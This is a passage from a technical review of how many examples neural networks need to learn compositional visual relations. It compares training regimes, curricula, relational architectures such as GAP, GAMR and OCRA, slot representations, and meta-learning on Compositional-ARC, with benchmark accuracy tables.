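The rich networks developed weights with this structure. An approximate formula predicts that their accuracy on new symbols is 91% after training on three symbols and 97% after five, whatever the length of the vectors, and simulations agreed closely. Lazy networks needed many more symbols. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the number required grows at worst with the square of the vector length, so doubling the length could quadruple it. The number of examples a network needs can therefore depend on a training setting as well as its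 architecture.

The lazy networks did eventually learn sameness, seemingly contradicting the theorem, but this is probably because their inputs don't match its assumptions. The theorem treats A on the left and A on the right as unrelated parts, whereas Tong and Pehlevan use the same vector for a symbol on either side. Random vectors also overlap slightly, so a new symbol resembles some old symbols slightly more than others. With enough training symbols, even a network with fixed features can use these small similarities.

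Rich training also helped on two of three image tasks. The networks had to match random black-and-white patterns, geometric shapes in different rotations, or photographs from the same category. On the first two tasks, richer networks generalised after seeing fewer patterns or shapes. On the photographs, the richest network did worst, possibly because it had overfitted the training images.

The theorem can therefore be only part of the explanation for CVR. The ResNet-50 that stayed at chance on the elementary shape rule after 1,000 examples could change its features during training, so the theorem does not imply that it had to fail.

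### Missing evidence and slow learning

Sometimes the training data don't determine the answer for a new combination. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) distinguishes this problem from slow learning, using a model in which every object has a position and every relation is a displacement. To learn that *a* stands in relation x to *b*, the model adjusts these values until *a* + x = *b*. If relation z always amounts to x followed by y, the displacements should satisfy z = x + y, but the model has to learn this from examples.

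Suppose a network learns three facts: x leads from *a* to *b*, y leads from *b* to *c*, and z leads from *d* to *e*. It could place *a*, *b* and *c* at positions 0, 1 and 3, making x a step of 1 and y a step of 2. If z is equivalent to x followed by y, it should be a step of 3, but the network could place *d* at 0 and *e* at 7, making z a step of 7. These positions fit all three facts perfectly, so further training on them changes nothing. Adding the fact that z leads from *a* to *c* would force z to be 3 and settle every other question that depends on it. Attributes can have the same problem if no training combination connects one group of colours and shapes with another.

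Rydel turns this into a general test by writing the facts as a matrix and finding its modes, which are independent patterns of change in the positions and displacements. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the facts constrain it. In the simplest network, the error in a mode shrinks over training time *t* in proportion to e^(−λt/τ), where τ is a constant. A mode with one-tenth the λ of another takes ten times as long to learn, and the error in a mode with λ = 0 never shrinks. The training facts determine a composition only if it doesn't depend on any mode with λ = 0.

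This explains three patterns of learning. A composition emerges gradually if its modes have small but positive λ, and does not emerge if the facts leave it undetermined. Many compositions can emerge together when one new fact constrains a mode they all share.

Rydel tested the predictions in 200 simulated worlds with networks of one to three layers. In the one-layer networks, the median time for a composition to emerge ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data, depending on the composition, and the theory predicted these times almost exactly. When a composition was undetermined, adding one linking fact raised accuracy on withheld questions from 11% or lower to 77% in one-layer networks and 100% in deeper ones.

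In a third experiment, one fact joined two structures that the networks had learned separately. The networks went from correctly answering about one of 80 questions across the two structures to answering at least 77 on average. This improvement took thousands of passes, with the median time to reach 72 correct answers ranging from 2,250 to 24,082 passes. In 468 of the 600 cases, the network lost at least one of its original facts along the way, nearly always temporarily.

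The proofs and tests concern linear networks in artificial worlds where relations are additive. Rydel leaves open whether the predictions hold for nonlinear networks, and none of the experiments involve images. Distinguishing slow learning from a missing fact is still useful when interpreting test results, because more training can help only with slow learning.

### Why composite rules are slow to find

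Even when the data determine a rule, training may take a long time to find it, because a partly correct solution can do no better than guessing. The standard example is parity, where each input is a list of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. The learner isn't told which *k*. With *k* = 2, this is a sameness task, since the product of two numbers is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ.

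Knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help, because it matches the label exactly half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the same is true of the product of any wrong set of numbers. If the label depends on three numbers, a learner that has found two of them predicts it no more accurately from their product than a learner that has found none.

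With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible rules, and each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 25 examples, almost certainly only the right rule is left, so lack of data isn't the obstacle. But learners that rely on noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent does, provably need a number of steps that grows at least roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent proportional to *k*. In experiments with up to 30 inputs and *k* up to 4, Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of network could learn parity within 100,000 steps, though not in every run, and that the time grew about as the theory predicts.

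For most of training, accuracy usually stayed near 50%, and then it rose abruptly. Training was slowly strengthening the weights on the right inputs long before accuracy improved. The networks weren't searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed early and none of them did. A network that scores at chance on a relational task may therefore be partway to learning the rule.

Well-designed composite tasks share this difficulty. In CVR's shape-and-size task, neither size nor outline alone identifies the odd image. This makes the task a good test of composition, but a network gains nothing from judging size better until it can also match outlines. A compositional task prior removes shortcuts, but it can also remove the partial gains in accuracy that would have guided training.

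*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) gives an early visual example. Each image contains three shapes, each made of five squares, in varying sizes and rotations, and the network must decide whether all three are the same. None of the general-purpose methods they tried did better than chance on new images. A network solved the task easily once its first stage had been trained to name the shape at each location. They suggested that the task was difficult because it composes two highly nonlinear tasks.

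Later results show that the hints were not essential. Gülçehre and Bengio got above chance without them by changing the architecture and the training method. *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 1% error on the same training set without hints. Tong and Pehlevan's rich networks learned a version with two shapes, also without a curriculum. The original failure was therefore due more to the training methods of the time than to a fixed limit of neural networks.

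### When easier examples help

Easier examples can restore the missing partial credit. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* for a task that combines information in the input with knowledge the network has to learn. In their example, the text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the network must answer which day John plays. To do so, it also needs to know that a quarterback plays football, which the text doesn't mention. In each of the *k* rounds of the mathematical version, the network applies a hidden rearrangement of *N* items and then another one given in the input.

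If every training example uses all *k* rounds, a broad class of learners that approximates gradient descent needs a number of steps or examples that grows exponentially with *k*. If training also includes examples with one round, two rounds, four rounds and so on, a transformer can learn the task from a number of examples proportional to about k⁴N⁶. Doubling *k* multiplies this number by 16, but squares an exponential requirement such as Nᵏ.

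Wang and colleagues prove that mixing easy and hard examples, rather than presenting them in order, also works, because each layer gets a useful signal only after the layer before it has learned its part. Both proofs use a simplified transformer with some weights already fixed in a suitable pattern. In an experiment, an ordinary transformer also learned the four-round task from a mixture of 100,000 examples with one, two and four rounds, but failed when all its examples had four rounds.

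CVR's joint training also mixes easy and hard rules, and it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the combination of insideness and contact from chance to 98%. The elementary rules may have supplied a signal that the combination lacked. That would also help explain why CVR's curriculum made most networks more efficient. However, the proofs are about rearranged symbols, and no one has shown that the same mechanism operates in images.

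Some functions can be learned in easy steps. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first number predicts the output by itself. Once a network has found it, the network has to search for only one more number to learn the second term, and then one more to learn the third. Theorists call such functions staircases. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no easy first step. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) shows a similar effect in tasks that each combine two parities, where the error falls in two separate drops as the network learns one parity and then the other. The average error over many simple parities fell smoothly even though the network learned each one abruptly, so an average over many rules, like CVR's, could hide sudden progress on individual rules.

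In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), a transformer trained on a curriculum of gradually longer problems or gradually shorter hints learned parity from 120 samples, compared with about 1.1 million without a curriculum. Parity is close to the most favourable case for a curriculum, so reductions this large are unlikely in most visual tasks.

Theory also indicates when a learner can do without intermediate answers. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), this depends on both the problem and the starting model. Conditions are favourable when each correct step raises the chance that the final answer passes. They are unfavourable for parity, where a single correct step does not affect that chance. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a curriculum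 can reduce what the starting model must be able to do, so that it needs some chance of success only on short blocks of a problem, not on the whole problem. Both papers study reasoning in sequences, not vision.

Easier examples can also mislead a network. In the moving-dot task of Strittmatter and colleagues, the correct key depends on whether colour and direction go together, so the task is a parity of two attributes. Starting with mostly yellow dots partly rewarded the simulated networks for learning a shortcut instead of a component of the rule.

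## Do architectures built around objects and relations need fewer examples?

An ordinary network has to learn what the objects are, how to compare them and which comparison matters, and learning one of these may not improve its accuracy until it has learned the others. Designers can reduce the number of examples it needs by building in some of this structure. On the same-different problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, the best such design is about 90% accurate with 500 training images, while a ResNet trained on 1,000 does little better than guessing. The advantage shrinks, and for some designs disappears, on rules that compare one relation with another.

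Two images from the test's first problem show how the designs work. The "same" image has two copies of an outline in different places, and the "different" image has two outlines that don't match.

### Comparing every pair

A Relation Network applies one small network to every pair of objects and combines the results. In *GAMR*, Vaishnav and Serre (2022) tested a version in which convolutional layers turn the image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors. It treats each of the 64 cells as an object, so it makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons. In the "same" image, only a few of these are between matching parts of the two copies, and many involve blank background. The network averages the results, and a final stage turns the average into an answer.

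WReN, the network that Barrett and colleagues tested on Raven-style matrices, compares whole panels. If each of the two images were a panel, WReN would compare the images with each other, but its convolutional layers would have to detect any matching outlines within an image.

The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) was also designed for matrices. It divides the vector for each panel into segments and applies the same small networks to every segment. If size and colour end up in different segments, examples of a rule about size also train the networks that process colour. The design encourages this separation but doesn't ensure it.

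### Selecting objects or regions

Slot attention sorts the contents of an image into a fixed number of vectors called slots. Each grid cell divides its influence among the slots, so the slots compete for it, and each slot is updated mainly from the cells that give it a large share. After a few rounds, the "same" image should have one slot for each outline and others for the background. Training needs no labels, because a decoder only has to reconstruct the image from the slots. Another network then has to compare the slots.

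GAMR (the Guided Attention Model for Reasoning) selects regions of the image one at a time. At each step, a controller produces a query that strengthens some image features and weakens others, and the model stores a summary of the result in memory. After four steps, it compares the stored summaries in pairs, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons instead of 4,096.

*Mind the Gap* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2024) introduced Glimpse-based Active Perception (GAP), which uses a fixed rule to decide where to look. The rule compares each 5 × 5 patch of pixels with its eight neighbours and picks the patch that stands out most, often at a corner. It then blocks out that spot and picks the next, 15 times per image in this test. Each glimpse supplies the content around a point and, separately, the point's coordinates.

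The coordinates can reveal a match without any memory of particular outlines. Suppose one copy has a sharp corner at (20, 30) and the other has the same corner at (80, 50). The offset is (60, 20), and every other pair of matching points will have the same offset, which doesn't happen with two different outlines.

### Passing on only the similarities

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of networks whose reasoning stage receives relations between objects but not the objects' own features. The relation is usually an inner product, which multiplies the corresponding entries of two vectors and adds the results.

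Suppose an encoder turns both copies in the "same" image into (1, 0), and the two outlines in the "different" image into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The inner product is 1 for the first pair and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the second, and the reasoning stage receives only these numbers. Two copies of an unfamiliar outline also give 1 if the encoder produces vectors of length one, so the model can recognize them as "same" without further training. A Relation Network receives the vectors themselves, and could learn that (1, 0) beside (1, 0) means "same" without learning anything about other outlines. The inner product also multiplies features, so it avoids the problem with sameness that Lippl and Stachenfeld proved for models that only add up parts.

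Webb and colleagues argue that this restriction lets the network learn from fewer examples. If the answer depends only on relations, the network has fewer possible representations to search, and at least one of them is still sufficient for the task.

The designs differ in what they do with the similarities:

- ESBN (the Emergent Symbol Binding Network) takes one object at a time and compares it with those in its memory. Each stored object has a second vector attached, which comes from a controller. The controller gets back these second vectors, weighted by similarity, and never receives the objects' features.
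- CoRelNet computes all the similarities at once and passes them on as a table.
- The Abstractor uses similarities to mix vectors that refer to objects, for instance by position, without describing them. It encodes the two sides of a comparison separately, so "larger than" can differ from "smaller than".
- OCRA (Object-Centric Relational Abstraction) computes similarities between slots, adds the slots' positions and uses a transformer to find patterns among the relations. Slot-Abstractor replaces that transformer with Abstractor layers.

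As first published, ESBN and CoRelNet compute only one similarity for each pair of objects, which is a weakness for composite rules. If shape and size count equally, two objects with the same shape but different sizes can get the same score as two objects with different shapes but the same size. The Abstractor can compute several similarities for each pair in parallel.

| Design | What is built in | What training or the designer must still supply |
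|---|---|---|
| Relation Network, WReN | One comparison procedure for all pairs | Useful objects, and a reason to ignore their irrelevant features |
| SCL | One procedure for all segments | Segments that correspond to attributes |
| Slot attention | Division of a scene into objects | Every comparison |
| GAMR | A few selected regions, compared in pairs | Where to look and what to compare |
| GAP | Where to look, with content and location kept apart | How to compare glimpses |
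| ESBN, CoRelNet, Abstractor | Reasoning from similarities | Separate objects, and what "similar" should mean |
| OCRA, Slot-Abstractor | Division into objects and reasoning from similarities | What "similar" should mean |

Each design therefore has part of a compositional inductive bias, but none has a set of elementary relations that it can select from and combine to represent a new rule.

### Accuracy with 500 images

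Kolner and colleagues compared these designs on all 23 problems of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained a separate network on each. Eleven problems involve judging whether shapes are the same, and the other 12 involve only spatial relations.

| Network | Same-different, 500 images | Same-different, 1,000 | Spatial, 500 | Spatial, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
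| ResNet | 54.9% | 56.9% | 85.2% | 94.9% |
| ResNet with attention | 62.3% | 68.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Transformer | 51.6% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| Abstractor | 51.0% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 60.9% |
| GAMR | 76.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| OCRA | 79.9% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Slot-Abstractor | 82.2% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 97.3% |
| GAP with transformer | 78.4% | 83.3% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GAP with Abstractor | 90.5% | 93.1% | 96.6% | 98.5% |

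The specialised designs have a large advantage on same-different problems and a much smaller one on spatial relations, which a ResNet already learns fairly well from 500 images. Trained on 250 images, GAP with the Abstractor scored 86.8% on the same-different problems, more than GAMR scored with 1,000. With 100 images it scored 74.3%, while the plain transformer and Abstractor were at chance.

With only its relational bottleneck, the Abstractor did no better than the transformer on same-different problems. When it also received glimpses, it was 12 points ahead with 500 training images. The plain Abstractor probably did no better because it received a fixed grid of image patches. A grid usually cuts two copies of an outline in different places, so the patches don't match even though the outlines do.

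Another experiment supports this explanation. With 1,000 training images, the Abstractor scored 93.1% on same-different problems when it received 15 glimpses centred on points that stood out, but 58.6% when it received 15 patches that weren't centred this way. Discarding the blank parts of an image was therefore not enough to produce the higher score.

These figures come from the best trained network on each problem, so a typical training run would probably do worse. Results also varied widely between problems, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points for GAP with the Abstractor on same-different problems at 500 images. People needed far fewer examples. In Fleuret and colleagues' experiment, those who succeeded had seen about six images on average before they began answering correctly.

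The comparison is also unequal because OCRA and Slot-Abstractor used a slot module pretrained on the training images of all 23 problems to separate shapes, while GAMR and GAP had no pretraining. Counting only the 500 labelled images therefore understates how much data OCRA and Slot-Abstractor were trained on.

### Learning from five characters

The Abstract Reasoning Tasks use 100 typographic characters as shapes. In the hardest version, networks train on problems made from five characters and are tested on the other 95. The table includes the 2026 design from *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, which converts slots into strings of bits and uses small look-up tables to compare them.

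| Task | Training examples | ResNet | OCRA | Slot-Abstractor | GAP with Abstractor | 2026 logic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 40 | 66.6% | 87.9% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Find the pair with the same relation | 480 | 49.9% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Complete a set of three | 360 | 50.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Continue a pattern such as ABA | 8,640 | 54.8% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 91.5% |

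Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first two tasks and 25% on the other two. After training on 40 examples, three designs could tell whether unfamiliar characters were the same with over 96% accuracy. The logic network's main advance is that it is smaller than OCRA, with 1.0 to 1.6 million adjustable weights compared with 2.1 million. It scores well below GAP on three of the four tasks, and its designers left GAP out of their comparison.

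Sharing one set of tables across all pairs does not seem to guarantee that the rules are independent of the objects' features, although the designers say it does. A table with two input bits can represent 2⁴ = 16 functions, including one that copies the first bit, which would pass on a feature of the first object.

### Unfamiliar shapes

In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) tested whether such networks had learned sameness itself. They trained six kinds of network on 28,000 images from the test's first problem, aiming for about 99% accuracy, and then tested them on 14 sets of images. One set had the original kind of outline, and the others had shapes such as filled polygons, arrows, rectangles or connected circles. Slot attention, GAMR and a third attention-based network tended to do better than a ResNet on the sets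 that were hardest for the ResNet, but no network was accurate on all 14.

ESBN performed at chance on every set, including the original one. It could learn the task only if each object was centred in its own image. These results seriously challenged the relational bottleneck, because Webb and colleagues cite ESBN as learning relational patterns from as few as four examples.

In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) gave ESBN two identical images of random dots, and it put the probability of "same" near 1. When they changed one pixel, that probability fell to almost 0. The network was comparing whole images rather than the objects in them. Its encoder barely changed during training and didn't need to, because even a random encoder gives identical images the same vector. That left little to learn, which is partly why four examples were enough.

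Defenders of ESBN replied that it assumes another system has already separated the objects. That answers only part of the criticism, because Puebla and Bowers did give each object its own image, and ESBN still failed when they moved the object within that image. Similarly, when Vaishnav and Serre shifted the typographic characters by up to five pixels, ESBN fell to chance at judging sameness.

GAP is the strongest evidence so far that a network can transfer sameness to shapes quite unlike its training images, though the transfer is imperfect and the training set was not small. After training on the same 28,000 images, GAP with the Abstractor averaged 89.6% on the 13 unfamiliar sets, compared with 79.8% for GAMR, 73.9% for OCRA, 72.8% for Slot-Abstractor and 71.2% for ResNet. GAP was slightly less accurate on straight lines and rectangles, where Kolner and colleagues point out that people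 might also find the differences hard to see. They chose between two ways of sampling pixels around a glimpse separately for each benchmark, and the other way gave 84.4% on this one.

### Relations between relations

Sameness is a simple relation. In 2024, Puebla and Bowers tested a composite rule that applies it at two levels. The network had to decide whether two pairs of shapes showed the same relation, as they do when the shapes within each pair are different. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar sets.

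| Task | Training images | ResNet-50 | GAMR | OCRA | Slots with Relation Network | CLIP transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching shape | 28,000 | 65.1% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 72.2% |
| Same or different | 28,000 | 68.9% | 79.8% | 73.9% | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Do two pairs show the same relation? | 98,000 | 66.3% | 72.3% | 65.4% | 50.0% | 71.8% |
| Which pair shows the same relation as this one? | 196,000 | 62.6% | 69.2% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 70.7% |

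OCRA's lead over ResNet-50 falls from 18 points on the first task to zero on the last two. The model that combines slots with a Relation Network couldn't learn the last two tasks even on familiar shapes. On the hardest task, a CLIP transformer did best, though it was pretrained on images and text and has no module for separating objects.

Failure to find the objects doesn't seem to be the cause. Puebla and Bowers found that in most of the object-based networks, the answers were influenced mainly by the pixels of the shapes. More varied training didn't solve the problem. GAMR, the best of three networks trained on nine kinds of image, still did much worse on four kinds withheld from training.

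OCRA scored 85.3% on the last task with typographic characters but only 62.5% here, even with 400 times as many training images. High scores on the characters are therefore weak evidence that a model can compare relations in general.

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test also includes composite rules. *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (2025) classifies about half its problems as relations between relations, so GAP's high average with 500 images must include success on some of them. But each network learned one problem from scratch, so the result isn't evidence that a network could reuse a learned relation in a new rule.

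### Reusing relations in new rules

Vaishnav and Serre directly tested whether GAMR could reuse what it had learned. They trained it on two simple problems, froze most of the network, and trained the remaining layers on a composite problem with ten images per category. They report that GAMR adapted quickly, while a copy first trained on two other problems stayed at chance. CVR's curriculum experiment had no such control.

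However, the result is hard to interpret. One composite problem asks whether four shapes arranged in a square are identical. GAMR was first trained to judge sameness and to recognise a square arrangement, but the shapes form a square in both categories, so only sameness distinguishes them. When trained only on the two-outline problem, GAMR scored 92.5% on the composite problem with no further training.

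It is also unclear why the control network scored at chance on the four-shape problem. One of the supposedly unrelated problems it was trained on involves finding pairs of identical shapes, and GAMR trained on that problem alone scored 84.4% on the four-shape problem.

GAMR transferred better than a ResNet in several other tests. After training on shapes that were identical apart from size and rotation, it scored 90.5% on the four-shape problem, compared with 49.8% for the ResNet. It also scored 90.9% on the simple two-outline problem. CVR's networks failed to transfer from a composite rule to an elementary one in this way, but the comparison favors GAMR because two identical outlines are a special case of what it had learned, in the same layout.

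GAMR also learned shortcuts. On the problem with two pairs of identical shapes, it identified only one pair, which was enough to answer correctly.

SCL provides better evidence of recombination. In *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning*, networks learned 35 rules, each applying one relation to one attribute, and then had to match rows that followed five withheld rules. For example, a network might learn "constant number" and a different rule about shape, and then be tested on "constant shape". SCL generalised best, followed by a vision transformer, WReN and ResNet-50. In a comparison with 25 people, SCL had an error rate of 26.8% and the people had 27.0%, while guessing would give 50%.

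SCL needed 400,000 training rows to do this, while the people had no training on the rules. Its structure helped it generalise but didn't make it learn from few examples. WReN, which was designed for relational reasoning, also finished behind the general-purpose vision transformer. On CVR, too, the advantage of a specialised design depended on the amount of data.

### When slots stop helping

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, measured what slots add to a strong pretrained vision model. They withheld 20% of the possible combinations of attributes, such as shape, size and material, and asked questions about scenes made from objects with those combinations. A transformer took as input either the model's 256 original vectors, called dense features, or seven slots computed from them.

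When training covered 40% of the combinations, slots raised a two-layer reader's accuracy on one dataset from 58.8% to 71.1%, but raised a five-layer reader's by only three points. When training covered 80%, the five-layer reader did better with dense features than with slots. In the hardest setting on each of the three datasets, slots improved the five-layer reader's accuracy by no more than 0.4 points.

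Models using slots needed fewer training images than those using dense features. On one dataset, with the larger reader, dense features caught up only at the full 40,000 images. The saving is less impressive with up to about 8,000 images, because both versions struggled to beat a network that received only the questions. The slot model had also received extra training on unlabelled images from the same dataset. Variety mattered more than quantity, as about 16,000 images with the widest range of objects were usually as good as 40,000 with half that range.

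Kapl and colleagues also gave a question-answering model the true attributes of every object, which is better input than any slot model could provide. The model answered almost every question about new combinations correctly when training had covered 80% of the possible combinations, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy when training had covered 20%. Perfect information about the objects therefore doesn't ensure compositional generalisation, because the model can still learn rules tied to the combinations in its training data.

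Slots can also discard information that a more capable model would use. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on questions about attributes and relations in images. Its accuracy was 61.9% with dense features and between 53.7% and 54.5% with three kinds of slots.

### Does the structure have to be built in?

When designers build structure into a network, they make some choices that it would otherwise learn, and those choices may suit only a narrow range of tasks. GAMR uses a preset number of steps, four for the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test and six for the typographic characters. GAP takes 15, 20 or 35 glimpses depending on the benchmark, and it directs them to areas of sharp local contrast, which works well for black outlines on white. In rendered scenes with three-dimensional objects, shadows and reflections can draw glimpses away from the objects. GAP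 still scored about 96% and 93% on two tasks with such scenes, roughly level with Slot-Abstractor, but these scenes are much simpler than photographs.

Networks may get some of the benefit without a special architecture. Tong and Pehlevan's "rich" networks needed fewer patterns to learn sameness than "lazy" ones did, and they stayed perfectly accurate as the images got larger, while the lazy ones got worse. However, the patterns always lined up with a grid, so the experimenters had already solved the problem that the plain Abstractor couldn't. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that even an ordinary convolutional network can learn sameness through meta-learning.

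Adding structure helps only when it matches what the task requires. Using a separate encoder for each attribute made Attribute Invariant Networks much better at recognising unseen combinations, but repeating the same layers hardly helped the looped transformer with unseen pairs of operations in COGITAO.

General-purpose models can also develop relational processing without being designed to. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) gave vision-language models a choice between an image with similar objects and one with the same relation. Larger and more capable models chose the relation more often. Early processing grouped images by their objects, and later processing grouped them by relation. Disabling the parts responsible for relations reduced performance on a separate set of grid puzzles more than disabling random parts did. This counts against the idea that relational reasoning requires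 a built-in bottleneck, but a bottleneck could still reduce the number of examples needed, because these models learned from far more data than the 40 to 500 examples that the specialised networks used.

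## Can meta-learning, test-time training or large pretrained models close the gap?

Researchers can keep a general-purpose network and change how it learns instead of building structure into it. In meta-learning, the network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. In test-time training, it keeps adjusting its weights after it receives a test problem. A large pretrained model has been trained on so much data that a new problem may resemble several earlier ones. Each approach has produced systems that learn a new rule from a handful of examples, and on one recent benchmark the best model needs fewer moves than a typical person. But the handful of examples doesn't include the data the systems learned from earlier.

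### Rules that change in every episode

Lake and Baroni introduced meta-learning for compositionality in 2023, using an invented language rather than images. As Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Compositional-ARC* (2025), the network trains on episodes, each with a few worked examples and some new instructions to interpret. The words change meaning from one episode to the next. One episode might show that "dax" stands for a green circle, "dax fep" for three green circles and "zup" for a red circle. The network then has to work out that "zup fep" stands for three red circles.

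Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 different grammars, with the meanings of words such as "dax" changing between them. If "dax" had always meant a green circle, the network could have stored that meaning in its weights and ignored the worked examples. Training instead rewarded inferring meanings from the examples and combining them. The trained network interpreted new instructions about as systematically as people did. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it learned each new grammar in context.

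By the time of the test, however, the network has had a great deal of practice with rules that build long expressions from shorter ones, because all its training grammars use them. It still has to find out which rules of this kind apply in the current episode.

### The visual grammar of Compositional-ARC

Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid. They used five kinds of transformation, each in two versions.

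| Transformation | Versions |
|---|---|
| Translation | One cell right, or one cell down |
| Rotation | A quarter turn clockwise or anticlockwise, around the object's top-left corner |
| Reflection | Horizontal or vertical |
| Extension | Growth into the neighbouring cells on the left, or above |
| Colour change | To red, or to orange |

An episode's visual grammar assigns a transformation to each of three indicators: an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour. Suppose L-shaped objects turn clockwise, green objects move one cell right, and any object that shares the grid with a grey diagonal line extends to the left. A green L on its own then turns and moves, and one that shares its grid with the grey line also extends.

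The network receives 12 study examples, each showing a grid before and after the change. Six show a single transformation, with two examples for each indicator, and the other six combine two transformations, with two examples for each pair of indicators. The query requires all three transformations together, a combination that no study example shows. The table shows how a green L changes in such a query, leaving out the grey line and the rest of the grid. The L is invented for illustration, and the transformations apply in the order just given.

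| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | · · ■ · | · · ■ · | · · ■ ■ |
| Turn clockwise | ■ ■ ■ · | ■ · · · | · · · · |
| Move right | · ■ ■ ■ | · ■ · · | · · · · |
| Extend left | ■ ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ · · | · · · · |

The result has six cells. If the extension came first, the upright L would gain three cells instead of two, and the result would have seven. The order of operations can therefore matter here, as it does in COGITAO. Examples of paired transformations can show the order, unlike examples of single ones.

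### Training and results

Mondorf and colleagues split 100,000 episodes into 82,908 for training and 8,546 each for validation and testing. They withheld some combinations of three transformations from training. For example, a network might be trained on translation, rotation and reflection together, but be given translation, rotation and extension together only in the test. Five kinds of transformation make ten such triples, and the validation and test episodes are 17% of the total, so training probably covered about eight of the ten. Because all five transformations and the number of steps were familiar from training, this tests systematicity, not productivity, in the terms of Hupkes and colleagues.

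The network is a transformer with 5.7 million weights. It reads each grid as 25 patches of 2 × 2 cells and produces its answer in the same form. During training it also had to reproduce the outputs of the study examples. An answer counts as correct only if all 100 cells are right. The next table gives the average accuracy over four choices of training and test triples, followed by the results when Mondorf and colleagues removed one component.

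| Version | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.7% | 6.0 |
| No copying of study outputs | 69.1% | 9.2 |
| No single transformations among the study examples | 75.3% | 13.0 |
| No pairs among the study examples | 21.0% | 19.1 |

Removing the single transformations and removing the pairs each left six study examples, so the number of examples can't explain why removing the pairs lowered performance much more. The network can still infer what each transformation does without seeing it alone, because each appears in two kinds of pair. Without the pairs, it has to go directly from one transformation to three, which Mondorf and colleagues suggest is the main difficulty. It also has no evidence about the order of the transformations, unless the generator always uses the same one. The effect of removing the single transformations is less certain, because the 11-point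 drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 13 over four splits.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network on a more varied dataset, in which objects could move or extend in any direction and take four new colours instead of two. The network scored 88.1% on unseen triples.

These scores are far above those of COGITAO's small transformers on unseen pairs, but the Compositional-ARC network had more help. Its grids were smaller, and its study examples showed every pair contained in the triple. It also had less opportunity to memorise, since the same transformation went with different shapes and colours in different episodes. It isn't clear which difference mattered most, but these scores, like those on TranSGrid, are evidence against a general inability of neural networks to recombine operations.

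### The cost of learning from 12 examples

The network learns a new grammar from 12 examples, but only after training on 82,908 related episodes. Each episode has 12 study examples and ten queries, so together they contain about 1.8 million solved grid pairs.

A rough count shows how much the training can narrow the learner's search. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to give the three indicators different kinds of transformation, and 2³ = 8 ways to choose a version of each, which makes 480 grammars, not counting which shape, colour and neighbour serve as indicators. A learner that knows how these grammars work only needs to find out which one applies, and one clear example for each indicator is nearly enough for that. Without that knowledge, it would have to consider every possible way of turning one grid into another. Training includes at least 170 episodes per grammar on average.

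This is the argument for reuse from the first section, with the training needed to discover the parts included. Meta-learning still requires that training but does it earlier, and the same training serves all the rules the network will later learn. This is worthwhile if there are many such rules and they resemble the training rules. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the method would perform on more complex transformations. A network trained on only these five transformations has no obvious way to learn a sixth from two examples.

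### Training during the test

Mondorf and colleagues compared their network with three general-purpose language models and two models that Franzen and colleagues had specialised for similar puzzles. The specialised models came first in a 2024 competition. In the easier condition, each model received three examples of the triple that the query required. In the harder one, it received the 12 study examples and had to combine the transformations itself. The figures come from one of the four splits.

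| Model | Triple shown in three examples | Triple never shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, at low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Specialised model, 3 billion weights | 85.9% | 0.9% |
| The same, with test-time training | – | 73.7% |
| Specialised model, 8 billion weights | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, with test-time training | – | 78.2% |
| Meta-learned networks, 5.7 million weights | 99.9% | 78.3% |

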